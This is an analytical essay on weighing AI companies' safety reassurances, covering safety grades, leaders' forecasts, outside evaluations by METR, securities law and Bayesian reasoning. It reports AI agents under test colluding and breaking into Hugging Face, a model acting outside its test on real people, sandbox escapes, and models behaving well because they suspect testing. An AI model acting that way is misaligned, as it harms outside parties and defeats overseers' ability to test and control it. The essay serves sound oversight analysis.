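The institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause if their models came close to danger. Yet the three leading companies' overall grades rose slightly. The overall grade also covers research, transparency and governance, and a company can improve in these areas while weakening its promises. The number of indicators and the reviewers can also change between editions, so a difference of a few hundredths isn't meaningful. Anyone checking whether companies keep their word will learn more from the specific findings than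 from the overall grade.

The Future of Life Institute also concluded that leaders' reassuring public messages at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI did not match how the companies did business or what laws they supported. It called stated commitments "an unreliable proxy" for actual safety practice. This is a judgement about the companies' behaviour, and the institute has strong views on AI safety. In 2023 it organised an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. When the new grades came out, its chair, Max Tegmark, said that AI companies were "sprinting toward a cliff", according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, which also notes that several of the reviewers share the institute's concerns. In a summary of the index, the institute says it wants to put pressure on companies' reputations.

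The institute's stance is a reason to discount the harshness of its grades, but not the facts they are based on, since anyone can compare two versions of a company's policy and see whether a promise has been removed. The institute's praise deserves somewhat more weight, because an organisation that thinks companies are racing towards disaster has little motive to flatter them.

The grades also depend on what companies disclose. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer the institute's survey. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies that let customers download and adapt their models, because those customers can add their own safety controls. That may explain part of Mistral's grade, but it does not explain why reviewers found that its leaders played down the most serious risks.

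### Forecasts that a safety problem would be solved

Forecasts about safety are far rarer than forecasts about capability, and few have a date. One exception came from Mustafa Suleyman, then head of the AI company Inflection and later of Microsoft AI. In June 2023 he wrote that hallucinations, the false statements that language models present as fact, "will be largely eliminated by 2025".

Suleyman was wrong, even if "by 2025" means the end of that year. In April 2025 OpenAI reported that its new o3 model gave false answers to 33% of a set of questions about public figures, compared with 16% for the previous model. Later models did better, but in September 2025 OpenAI researchers still described hallucination as a fundamental challenge. It is hard to measure how far off he was, because he named no test and error rates vary enormously with the questions.

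OpenAI's aim of solving superintelligence alignment in four years is better defined. The company wrote that a solution would include evidence and arguments that convince the machine learning and safety community, so OpenAI can't declare success by itself. It also called the goal incredibly ambitious and said it might fail. Under the earlier rule for goals, the aim still belongs in the record, but without a probability.

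OpenAI looks unlikely to meet its July 2027 deadline. In September 2026 its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, judged that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling up responsibly at full speed for much longer. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) also wrote that researchers have no satisfactory theory of how a model will apply its training to new situations, and probably won't develop one soon without help from more powerful AI. He reported that OpenAI's main way of checking its models, reading their written reasoning, was becoming less dependable. He did see progress, describing GPT-6 Astra as much better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. His assessment is unusually credible because he was admitting that his own company had not finished a job it had hoped to complete within the next ten months.

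In 2023, Anthropic hoped that its safety policy would push it to build stronger safeguards, that other companies would adopt similar policies, that danger thresholds would help people agree about the risks, and that governments would step in by the time safeguards became too hard for one company. In 2026, it judged that its hopes about safeguards and other companies had largely come true. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published similar frameworks within months of the 2023 policy. Its hopes about thresholds and governments had not come true, which was part of why it rewrote the policy.

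The hopes that came true were mostly about things AI companies could do themselves. In another example, Anthropic published its plan for ASL-3 protections in October 2024 and had them running seven months later. The plan included real-time filters on requests and answers and a process for quickly fixing weaknesses. Outsiders can check the timing, but not how well the filters would hold against a skilled attacker.

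Leaders have also been right about dangers. In July 2023 Amodei told the US Senate that within two to three years AI systems might be able to supply the missing steps in making biological weapons, so that many more people could carry out large attacks. By February 2026 Anthropic described its most powerful models as able to give significant help to people with basic technical training. But it also said that a large laboratory trial had ambiguous results, so the forecast seems to have been right about the direction and roughly right about the date, but perhaps not about how much help attackers would get. In June 2025 OpenAI predicted that its coming models would reach its "high" level of biological risk. A month later it gave one of them that rating, but as a precaution, and it was judging its own forecast.

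In this small group, leaders did well when they predicted that a danger was coming or that their engineers would finish a defined piece of work. They did badly when they predicted that researchers would solve a deep problem or that institutions outside the company would act. Many of the largest reassurances about AI fall into these less reliable categories. But there are fewer than ten forecasts, and nobody has collected the ones people have forgotten, so it would be unwise to turn this pattern into a correction factor.

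### The break-in at Hugging Face

Safeguards seldom face a serious test in public, but some of OpenAI's did in July 2026, when AI agents it was evaluating for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that had nothing to do with the evaluation. METR investigated and found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been exchanging messages, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

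Seven months earlier, in a December 2025 post about its models' growing hacking ability, OpenAI wrote that it relied on a combination of access controls, hardened infrastructure, monitoring and controls on what could leave its systems. It did not claim that these protections would stop everything, but a reader would reasonably have concluded, wrongly, that agents under test couldn't attack another company.

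OpenAI's framework made a narrower promise, requiring adequate safeguards before release for models rated "high" risk, but during development only for models rated "critical", the next level up. The break-in happened during testing, so OpenAI could have followed these rules exactly and still had the accident. A listener who remembered only that OpenAI "has safeguards for dangerous models" would have missed that the promise mostly covered released models.

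The model's confinement failed, and so did its training. Pachocki wrote that the agents kept to one rule, not to manipulate people into helping them, but clearly took other actions that were outside the task and against the spirit of what OpenAI had taught them. He used this as an example of how training can work well in familiar situations and fail in new ones. Because both safeguards failed in the same incident, it would be a mistake to treat them as independent and multiply their failure rates.

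One break-in isn't enough to tell how often the safeguards fail. If a company runs 1,000 tests and its confinement works 99.9% of the time, there is a 63% chance of at least one escape. OpenAI's controls could have been that good or much worse, and outsiders can't tell which without knowing how many similar tests ended without trouble. But even 99.9% may be too low for a system that can attack other companies, and a reassurance that gives no failure rate omits the information listeners need most.

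On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the incident. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. The known facts do not establish that the attack was foreseeable, because a safeguard can fail without anyone having had good reason to expect it. If the case continues, the state's lawyers may obtain internal documents showing what OpenAI's staff knew about the weaknesses before July, and whether anyone had warned the people who were reassuring the public.

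## Looking for evidence that does not depend on the speaker

Lawyers can demand a company's internal documents, but usually only after something has gone wrong. Someone who has to judge a reassurance before then can look for evidence that would be equally strong whoever made the claim. The company keeps some control over all the main kinds of such evidence. From weakest to strongest, they are the company's published reasoning, its published test results, tests by outsiders, and investigations by outsiders who can see inside the company and are free to publish.

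### How far sponsors tilt their own studies

A company that tests its own model is much like a manufacturer that pays for a trial of its own drug, and researchers have measured how sponsorship affects drug trial results. The standard reference is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), a review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues for Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical evidence. It drew on 75 studies that together compared more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

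Lundh and colleagues reported their findings as risk ratios. A risk ratio of 2, for example, would mean that manufacturer-sponsored studies were twice as likely as other studies to have a favourable finding.

| Favourable finding | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Results on whether the treatment works | 1.27 | 1.19 to 1.37 |
| Results on harms | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 |
| Overall conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 |

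If 55 of every 100 independent studies found that a treatment worked, about 70 of every 100 sponsored studies would. The figure for harms is the closest parallel to a safety reassurance, but it is the least certain. *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs* notes that an earlier edition of the review found sponsored studies less likely to find harms. However, the 2017 edition's confidence interval includes the possibility of no difference.

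The sponsored studies did at least as well as the others on the usual checks of trial quality, and they were more likely to have proper blinding (people in the trial didn't know who was getting the real treatment). The bias therefore probably comes from choices that those checks miss, such as comparing a drug with a weak alternative or leaving a disappointing trial unpublished. Sponsored studies were also more likely to have conclusions that didn't match their results.

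Industry-funded trials seem to favour the sponsor less often when they also have other funders. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 industry-funded trials. Results favoured the sponsor in 92.1% of those funded by industry alone and 80.1% of those with mixed funding. Publishing the full trial plan made no clear difference. Results favoured the sponsor in 89.7% of the trials that published one and 84% of those that didn't, a gap that could easily be chance.

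Nobody has measured the equivalent bias in AI safety testing, but it could well be larger. Drug companies generally have to register a trial before it starts and show a regulator the data before they can sell the drug, while AI developers mostly write their own tests and decide which results to report.

### Published reasoning

If a company publishes its argument, outsiders can check whether the conclusion follows from the evidence. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026) reviewed the argument and found that it didn't adequately support the conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a survey of how people used the model, but the survey was small, the answer options were coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also thought the argument missed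 the possibility that AI could substantially speed up AI research before it could fully automate it.

METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model and the lack of public reports of Opus 4.6 automating a key field since its release. A listener who spotted the bad argument would have been right to give it little weight, but not to decide that the model was dangerous.

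The company still chooses which facts go into the argument. Anthropic's next risk report, in August 2026, was 186 pages long and contained some unflattering facts. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed that its classifiers, the filters that screen for dangerous requests, had an eleven-month gap it hadn't noticed earlier. During those months, its chemical and biological safeguards were weaker than the company believed. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thought better of the company for disclosing so much, "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it". Readers of any published argument have to make that presumption, however long the document is.

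### Published test results

Test results are harder to distort than arguments, but a company can still report a score without explaining why it shows that a model is safe. This is the main complaint in *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims*, a 2025 analysis by Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the website AI Lab Watch.

One of his cases was OpenAI's o3 model. OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to help novices create known biological threats, which implied that o3 could not yet do so. It published results from four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. o3 scored so well on one that OpenAI called the test close to useless for measuring further progress, and it matched or substantially beat human experts on the other three. Stein-Perlman pointed out that these scores seem to suggest a dangerous model, or at least don't rule one out.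 OpenAI may have had good reasons for its conclusion, but it didn't give them or say what score would have changed its mind.

Stein-Perlman also argued that companies underestimate their models by testing them badly. When outside researchers repeated some of Meta's hacking tests with better methods, the score on one set of tasks rose from 5% to 100%. Anthropic scored its Sonnet 3.6 model at 0.21 on part of RE-Bench, the set of machine-learning research problems, while METR had scored the same model at 0.51. Anthropic said its scores weren't directly comparable with METR's but didn't explain the difference.

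Even the number of attempts allowed can change a result. Google DeepMind first gave its model one attempt at each AI research task and reported a score of about 0.15. When it later allowed several attempts, the score rose to about 0.72. A model that succeeds on a task 10% of the time has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. If a single success is enough to cause harm, ten attempts may be the fairer test.

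Stein-Perlman says he picked the examples of poor testing because they were bad, so they don't show how common the problem was. One reader replied that high thresholds might be defensible, because the tests didn't require the long memory and continuous learning that real work does. The Meta case supports both of them, because Stein-Perlman thinks Meta's model did lack dangerous hacking abilities, although Meta's tests hadn't shown it.

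Companies have since addressed part of his criticism. OpenAI and Anthropic now rely more on safeguards, so they less often have to argue that ambiguous scores show a model is harmless. Anthropic also sets out its argument at length in its risk reports. But by August 2026, models scored so close to the top of Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research that the tests could no longer distinguish between them. More recent models also sometimes suspect that they are being tested, which makes good behaviour in a test harder to interpret.

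### Tests by outsiders

Outside testers can choose their own tasks, and they don't need the model to pass. But they depend on the company for time with the model and usually for background information. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) assessed how well the model could do AI research. METR had ten business days to run a small number of tests. Its main evidence was information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. METR wasn't paid, and it approved the final text, but Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before publication.

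A listener who read that an independent group had tested Mythos 5.1 might have assumed the testing was more independent than it was. If poor testing had made Anthropic's 212 scores too low, METR's own tests could have caught some of the errors, but probably not most of them. In Goldman's terms, a second expert who works mainly from the first expert's figures adds little evidence.

METR's terms have varied widely between projects. In October 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the August report, and Anthropic could have blocked its publication. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers didn't change any of their conclusions. Even an unused veto is a problem, because the public would probably never hear about a blocked review. Five favourable published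 reviews would be weaker evidence if another five had been blocked.

### Outsiders inside the company

In the same month, Anthropic announced better terms in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It said it had begun giving a METR team access much like an employee's, and that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate. According to Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026), six METR researchers would have company laptops, office space and internal tools. Anthropic gave up the right to block publication. It can still require METR to remove information in narrow categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data and details of how Anthropic builds its models, but METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

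Anthropic compared the arrangement to regulators placing examiners inside large banks. The comparison somewhat overstates the arrangement's independence, because a bank can't choose or dismiss its examiners, whereas Anthropic invited METR and could presumably stop inviting it.

The first major test of deep access was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up AI development, which affects how long companies have to prepare safeguards.

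Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes METR's access to Anthropic. From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. Anthropic didn't pay METR but gave it free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing data. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that METR saw scores for unreleased models but neither asked for nor received access to try them.

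Most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or three times. On its main measure, an index that combines many benchmarks, scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up.

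Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at released models could argue that there had been one jump, with the rate of progress otherwise unchanged. Internal scores for unreleased models made that explanation much harder to defend.

Asking staff how much AI was speeding things up would have given a very different number. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees said on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Both figures could be right, because someone who can set up an experiment 12 times faster may still have to wait for it to run.

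### What METR couldn't publish

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the November assessment, a much broader right than it described in October. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including key intermediate measurements, estimates of how fast Anthropic's training methods were improving, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

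Anthropic's reason is plausible, since a method for faster AI research would help every competitor and publishing it could make the danger worse. But readers who can't see the evidence have to trust METR instead of Anthropic. Whether that is an improvement depends on METR's interests and how willing it is to contradict the company.

METR disclosed that a member of its team had discussed a job at Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. Midway through the project, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. METR hadn't reached a conclusion, and the public still doesn't know the answer. Outsiders were unable to settle the same kind of question about OpenAI's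 promised 20%.

The best reason to trust METR is that it contradicted Anthropic. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). METR had read the private version of the same document, where, according to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate was a speed-up of just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using figures from the private version, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97.

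So the public sentence was probably true, but it gave the wrong impression. Readers of "not yet by a factor of 2" might imagine 1.3 or 1.5. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Outsiders could not have found this by checking the published statement more carefully, because the problem lay in the difference between the two versions.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that the models had crossed the early-warning threshold in Anthropic's safety policy by then. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but describes the investigation as her colleagues' work, went further, saying that the threshold for dramatic acceleration appeared to have been crossed already. Because METR was willing to say Anthropic had understated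 the speed-up, its agreement that the risk was low deserves more weight than agreement from a reviewer who had never objected to anything.

The table compares the terms of METR's recent work with Anthropic.

| Work | What METR could see | What Anthropic could do to the text |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | company data, an interview and ten business days with the model | review and edit it |
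| Misalignment review, October 2026 | the internal risk report | block it or redact any part |
| Acceleration assessment, November 2026 | internal data and about fifteen interviews | redact any non-public information |
| New arrangement, announced October 2026 | access much like an employee's | redact narrow categories agreed beforehand |

Redactions don't always matter this much. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR stated that the companies had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where noted. A statement like that is worth looking for in any outside review, because without it a reader can't tell whether a redacted passage contained a customer's name or the main reason to worry. Including it reveals no company secrets.

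### Statements that carry a legal penalty

On 10 November 2026, five days after METR published, Anthropic addressed the same subject in a document with legal consequences. It amended the registration statement that American law required it to file before its planned sale of shares to the public. Anthropic wrote that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

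Anthropic conceded more here than in its public statement in August, but less than Cotra thought the evidence supported. A company meets the policy's threshold if it either observes or expects the speed-up, so Anthropic could admit to meeting it without saying that its current models had already doubled the pace. Outsiders can't tell whether the change came from METR's findings, newer data or the lawyers who worked on the filing.

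Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets people who buy shares sue if a registration statement misstates a material fact, meaning one that a reasonable investor would consider important. They can also sue if it leaves out a material fact that the law required or that readers needed to avoid being misled. The company can be liable even for an innocent mistake. Someone who deliberately lies in the document can go to prison for up to five years.

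Interviews and blog posts carry less legal risk. Investors can sue over them under a different provision, Rule 10b-5, but must show that the speaker lied or was reckless. If Amodei or Altman sincerely believes a false reassurance and wasn't reckless, he isn't liable under the rule. The rule therefore deters lies much better than it corrects motivated reasoning.

Since January 2026, California's SB 53, the law that Anthropic had backed, has barred developers of the most advanced models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks or how they manage them. The law defines catastrophic risks roughly as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue also may not misdescribe how well they follow their own safety frameworks, which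 gives some legal force to commitments that outsiders otherwise have to assess from public documents.

SB 53 exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. Only the state's attorney general can seek penalties, and the maximum is $1 million per violation. That is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that takes in just over $500 million, and the leading developers earn far more. The embarrassment of losing such a case would probably hurt them more than the fine.

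Legal liability can make a company's statements more accurate. If a leader says that the company's filters block 98% of attacks in a particular test when the true figure is 90%, an investor's lawyers may later find the true figure in the company's files. The company therefore has a good reason to check the number before the leader says it. Liability works best for specific statements about things that have already happened.

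The same pressure can make a company vague. American courts often dismiss claims like "our safeguards are industry-leading" as puffery, too general for a reasonable investor to rely on. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion in a registration statement isn't a false statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong, although omitting facts about its basis can make it misleading. "We believe our safeguards are adequate" is therefore much safer to publish than "our safeguards block 98% of attacks", but it gives listeners much less information.

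A company can also reduce its legal risk by saying nothing. In *Macquarie* (2024), the Supreme Court held that silence alone doesn't violate the part of Rule 10b-5 that covers misleading statements, though a half-truth can. A company that publishes two of its three safety tests may therefore take more legal risk than one that publishes none. Companies preparing to sell shares also limit what they say in public, because the law restricts promotion before an offering. These rules make silence less suspicious. SB 53 limits how much large developers can leave unsaid by requiring them to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. Developers may redact trade secrets and security details, but they must describe and justify the redactions as far as they safely can and keep the unredacted version for five years.

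Liability also changes which statements in a filing deserve attention. A warning that may hurt a company in an interview protects it in a registration statement, because investors who lose money can't easily claim they weren't warned. Companies therefore list almost everything that could go wrong, so a warning that an AI model might escape control is weak evidence that anyone expects it to. An admission that something has already happened is much stronger evidence. Courts have sometimes found it misleading to warn that a problem "could" occur when the company knew that it already had, so the choice between "could" and "has" can be informative.

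Someone weighing a leader's reassurance can check whether the company makes the same claim in its filings, where a mistake could lead to a lawsuit. If a leader says in interviews that the safeguards are strong enough, but the company says in its filings only that they may fail, the company wasn't willing to risk a lawsuit on the stronger claim. That claim may still be true, because careful lawyers remove true statements too.

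## Calculating how much a reassurance should change a belief

A listener who has looked at a company's filings, its record and the outside tests can use Bayes' rule to combine them into a single belief and see how much each piece of evidence should change it. Suppose she starts 70% confident that a safeguard is adequate. She thinks the company would reassure the public with probability 0.95 if the safeguard is adequate and 0.80 if it isn't. Unless a source is named, the inputs to this section's calculations are illustrative, because nobody has measured how often AI companies reassure people wrongly.

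Write A for "the safeguard is adequate" and R for "the company reassures". Bayes' rule gives two equations:

P(A | R) = P(A) × P(R | A) ÷ P(R)

P(not A | R) = P(not A) × P(R | not A) ÷ P(R)

Dividing the first by the second gets rid of P(R), the overall chance of a reassurance. The left side becomes the odds on A after the reassurance, meaning the probability that A is true divided by the probability that it is false. The right side is the odds before the reassurance, multiplied by the likelihood ratio:

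new odds = old odds × P(R | A) ÷ P(R | not A)

A belief of 70% corresponds to odds of 7 to 3, or 2.33. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.80, or 1.19, and multiplying the odds by it gives new odds of 2.77. To turn these back into a probability, she divides the odds by one plus the odds (2.77 ÷ 3.77) and gets 73.5%.

Counting cases gives the same answer. Of 1,000 such safeguards, 700 are adequate, and companies offer reassurances on 665 of them. The other 300 are inadequate, and companies offer reassurances on 240 of those. That makes 905 reassurances, of which 665, or 73.5%, are true.

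If the company declines to reassure, the ratio is 0.05 ÷ 0.20, or 0.25, and her belief falls to 37%. She should expect this only 95 times in 1,000. The small rise after a reassurance is much more likely and exactly offsets this large fall, so on average her belief stays at 70%.

| Evidence | Probability if adequate | Probability if inadequate | Likelihood ratio | Belief, starting from 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
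| Company reassures | 0.95 | 0.80 | 1.19 | 73.5% |
| Company declines to reassure | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 37% |
| Safeguard passes an outside test | 0.90 | 0.30 | 3 | 87.5% |
| Safeguard fails an outside test | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.14 | 25% |

Passing the outside test raises her belief five times as much as the reassurance does, because an inadequate safeguard usually fails the test, but a company with an inadequate safeguard usually still reassures people. If the test result and the reassurance are independent, she can multiply their ratios to get 3.56, which raises her belief to 89%. If the company is reassuring people only because the safeguard passed the test, the reassurance adds no evidence, and her belief should stay at 87.5%.

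### When the speaker's reliability is uncertain

The figure of 0.80 leaves out a lot of uncertainty about the speaker. The philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann made that uncertainty explicit in *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003). In the simplest version of their model, a source is either reliable and reports the truth, or unreliable and gives a report unrelated to the truth. A leader who is unreliable in this sense may still be sincere.

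Let *r* be the probability that the leader is reliable and *a* the probability that an unreliable leader would reassure. The likelihood ratio of a reassurance is then

[*r* + (1 − *r*) × *a*] ÷ [(1 − *r*) × *a*].

If *r* is 0.5 and *a* is 0.9, the ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.45, or 2.1, and a belief of 70% rises to 83%. The listener in the first example was much more suspicious, since her figures of 0.95 and 0.80 imply a 15% chance that the company is reliable (*r*) and a 94% chance that it would give the reassurance if it weren't (*a*).

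The reassurance should also change her opinion of the leader. She thought the safeguard was 70% likely to be adequate, so she expected a reliable leader to give a reassurance 70% of the time. She expected an unreliable leader to give one 90% of the time. Hearing a reassurance therefore lowers the probability that he is reliable from 50% to 44%. If he had warned that the safeguard was inadequate, that probability would have risen to 75%, because an unreliable leader rarely gives such a warning.

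Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018) studied this two-way influence between people's views of a source and of its message in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*. Ordinary people seem to reason in roughly this way. Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch tested how people revise their beliefs when sources are independent or share a background, and their results supported Bovens and Hartmann's model. At first, participants thought less of a source that vouched for something unlikely.

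Unlike Bovens and Hartmann's model, Erik Olsson's allows for a source that is worse than random and tends to report the opposite of the truth. Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020) compared the two models using simulations in *Formal models of source reliability*. They found surprising similarities as well as important differences, but concluded that some questions about how people ought to reason remain unresolved. One danger is that a listener who judges leaders by whether they agree with her will come to trust the ones who repeat what she already believes.

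Two reasonable people who trust different sources can also move further apart after hearing the same statements. Suppose both start at 70%, then hear a company call its safeguard adequate and a critic call it inadequate. The first listener multiplies the odds by 3 for the company's statement and divides them by 1.2 for the critic's. The second multiplies by 1.2 for the company's and divides by 3 for the critic's. They end at 85% and 48%. Henderson and Gebharter show in *The role of source reliability in belief polarisation* that this can happen even if nobody's prior view of the question affects how they read the evidence. When people disagree about a leader's reassurance, comparing how far they trust each source may therefore be more useful than repeating the evidence.

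### Adding the capability record

A leader's record of capability forecasts affects this calculation through *r*. Suppose the listener thinks a leader is 50% likely to be a reliable judge of capabilities and, separately, 50% likely to be a reliable judge of safety. She then learns that his capability forecasts have been poor, which she thinks is four times as likely if he is an unreliable judge of capabilities as if he is a reliable one. Her probability that he is a reliable judge of capabilities falls to 20%.

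The effect of that fall on his reliability on safety depends on the correlation between the two kinds of reliability. If the correlation were 1, his reliability on safety would also fall to 20%. The studies of political experts and finance chiefs found correlations of about 0.4 between related kinds of judgement. With both kinds of reliability starting at 50%, a correlation of 0.4 lowers his reliability on safety by 40% of the 30-point fall, or 12 points, to 38%.

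| Correlation between the two kinds of reliability | Reliability on safety after a poor capability record | Belief in the safeguard after his reassurance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 83% |
| 0.1 | 47% | 82% |
| 0.4 | 38% | 80% |
| 1 | 20% | 75% |

At a correlation of 0.4, a bad record lowers her final belief by about three percentage points. A good record that was equally strong evidence in the other direction would raise it from 83% to 87%. Even these effects may be too large. A ratio of four is high for a record of three or four scorable forecasts, and in the tournament on existential risk, people's short-term accuracy had almost no relationship to how much long-term risk they expected. Converting a correlation between scores into a simple split between reliable and unreliable people is also a rough approximation.

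A leader's forecasting record matters more for claims about what a model can't do, such as "this model won't be able to do that for three years", because the person weighing the claim can use the record to correct the date directly.

### Why repetition adds so little

If the listener in the first example heard the same company reassure people ten times and multiplied her odds by 1.19 each time, her belief would rise from 70% to 93%, even if nothing about the safeguard had changed.

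Once a company has adopted a position, its chief executive will repeat it in interviews and its spokespeople will repeat it to journalists, whether or not the safeguard is adequate. These repetitions add no new evidence, just as the second expert in Goldman's example adds none by agreeing with the first regardless. Madsen and colleagues studied sources that are partly dependent because they share a background. Two executives who read the same internal memo before speaking are much closer to being one source than those sources are.

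A later statement does count if the company has seen new evidence and could have changed its position. After a serious incident, for example, the listener can estimate how likely the company would have been to keep its old wording if the incident had revealed a real weakness. That is less likely if the company has changed its wording before, so keeping the wording is then stronger evidence that the incident revealed no such weakness.

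On 25 June 2026, Anthropic corrected the summary of its safety report on Claude Mythos 5, changing its description of the alignment risk from "low" to "very low" to match the main text. By September, in its report on Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm as "low rather than very low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests. A reader who treated both ratings as the same general reassurance would have missed that the second was less reassuring.

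### Anthropic's rating of Claude Mythos 5.2

Anthropic released its next models on 9 November 2026. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse and is open to everyone, while organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to use Mythos. Anthropic again rated the risk of unsafe behaviour in high-stakes settings as low.

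"Low" is too vague for a listener to find true or false, even in principle. Anthropic's long argument about earlier models, in its August risk report, has the same problem. Anthropic claimed that an unknown, severe and pervasive fault in a model's aims was "very unlikely", and that catastrophic harm from such a fault was "somewhat likely to be mitigated". If the first phrase means 3% and the second means 60%, there is a 1.2% chance that a model has the fault and the safeguards don't contain the harm. Some people would call that low and others would be horrified. Anthropic may have had smaller numbers in mind.

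For this calculation, the rating is correct if someone who watched everything the model did in a year of real use, including the near misses, would still call the risk low. Someone who is 75% confident in the rating therefore sees a 25% chance that the risk is higher than "low", not a 25% chance of catastrophe.

Before looking at evidence about Mythos 5.2, a listener can form a starting belief from its predecessors. People had used Anthropic's earlier models widely without a catastrophe. But Anthropic had rated Mythos 5 "very low" before the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, tested its hacking ability. In 9 of 43 runs (21%), the model took actions outside the test that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The testers had switched off the safeguards against hacking and deliberately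 allowed internet access, so ordinary users would have met a more restricted model. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with a confident rating. A starting belief of 70% seems reasonable, as does anything from 50% to 80%.

Anthropic based its rating largely on test results, some of which are public. A listener who counts those results separately should credit the rating only for what else Anthropic knows, such as the results of unpublished tests and the model's conduct inside the company. A ratio of 1.1 gives a little credit for this extra knowledge.

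Outside agreement with a company's reassurance adds less evidence than it might seem to. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) "tentatively" agreed that the risk was low, and his agreement is more credible because he objected to another of Anthropic's decisions about the same model. But he relied mostly on Anthropic's own safety report, and he described its risk assessments as "ultimately a function of vibes", although he thought most of the resulting decisions were good.

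A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits what a model can reach. Anthropic reported fewer sandbox escapes by Mythos 5.2 in controlled tests (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*).

How much this result should change a belief depends on how often a dangerous model would also score well. Suppose a model that deserves a low risk rating would score this well 90% of the time, and a more dangerous model that believed the scenario was real would do so 30% of the time. The likelihood ratio is then 90/30, or 3.

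But a dangerous model might recognise the test and behave well because of it. Let *w* be the probability that it would do this, and suppose that it would then score this well 90% of the time, like a safe model. The ratio becomes

0.9 ÷ (0.9 × *w* + 0.3 × (1 − *w*)).

This is 3 if *w* is 0, 1.5 if *w* is one-half, and 1 if *w* is 1. When *w* is 1, a good score provides no evidence, because every model gets one.

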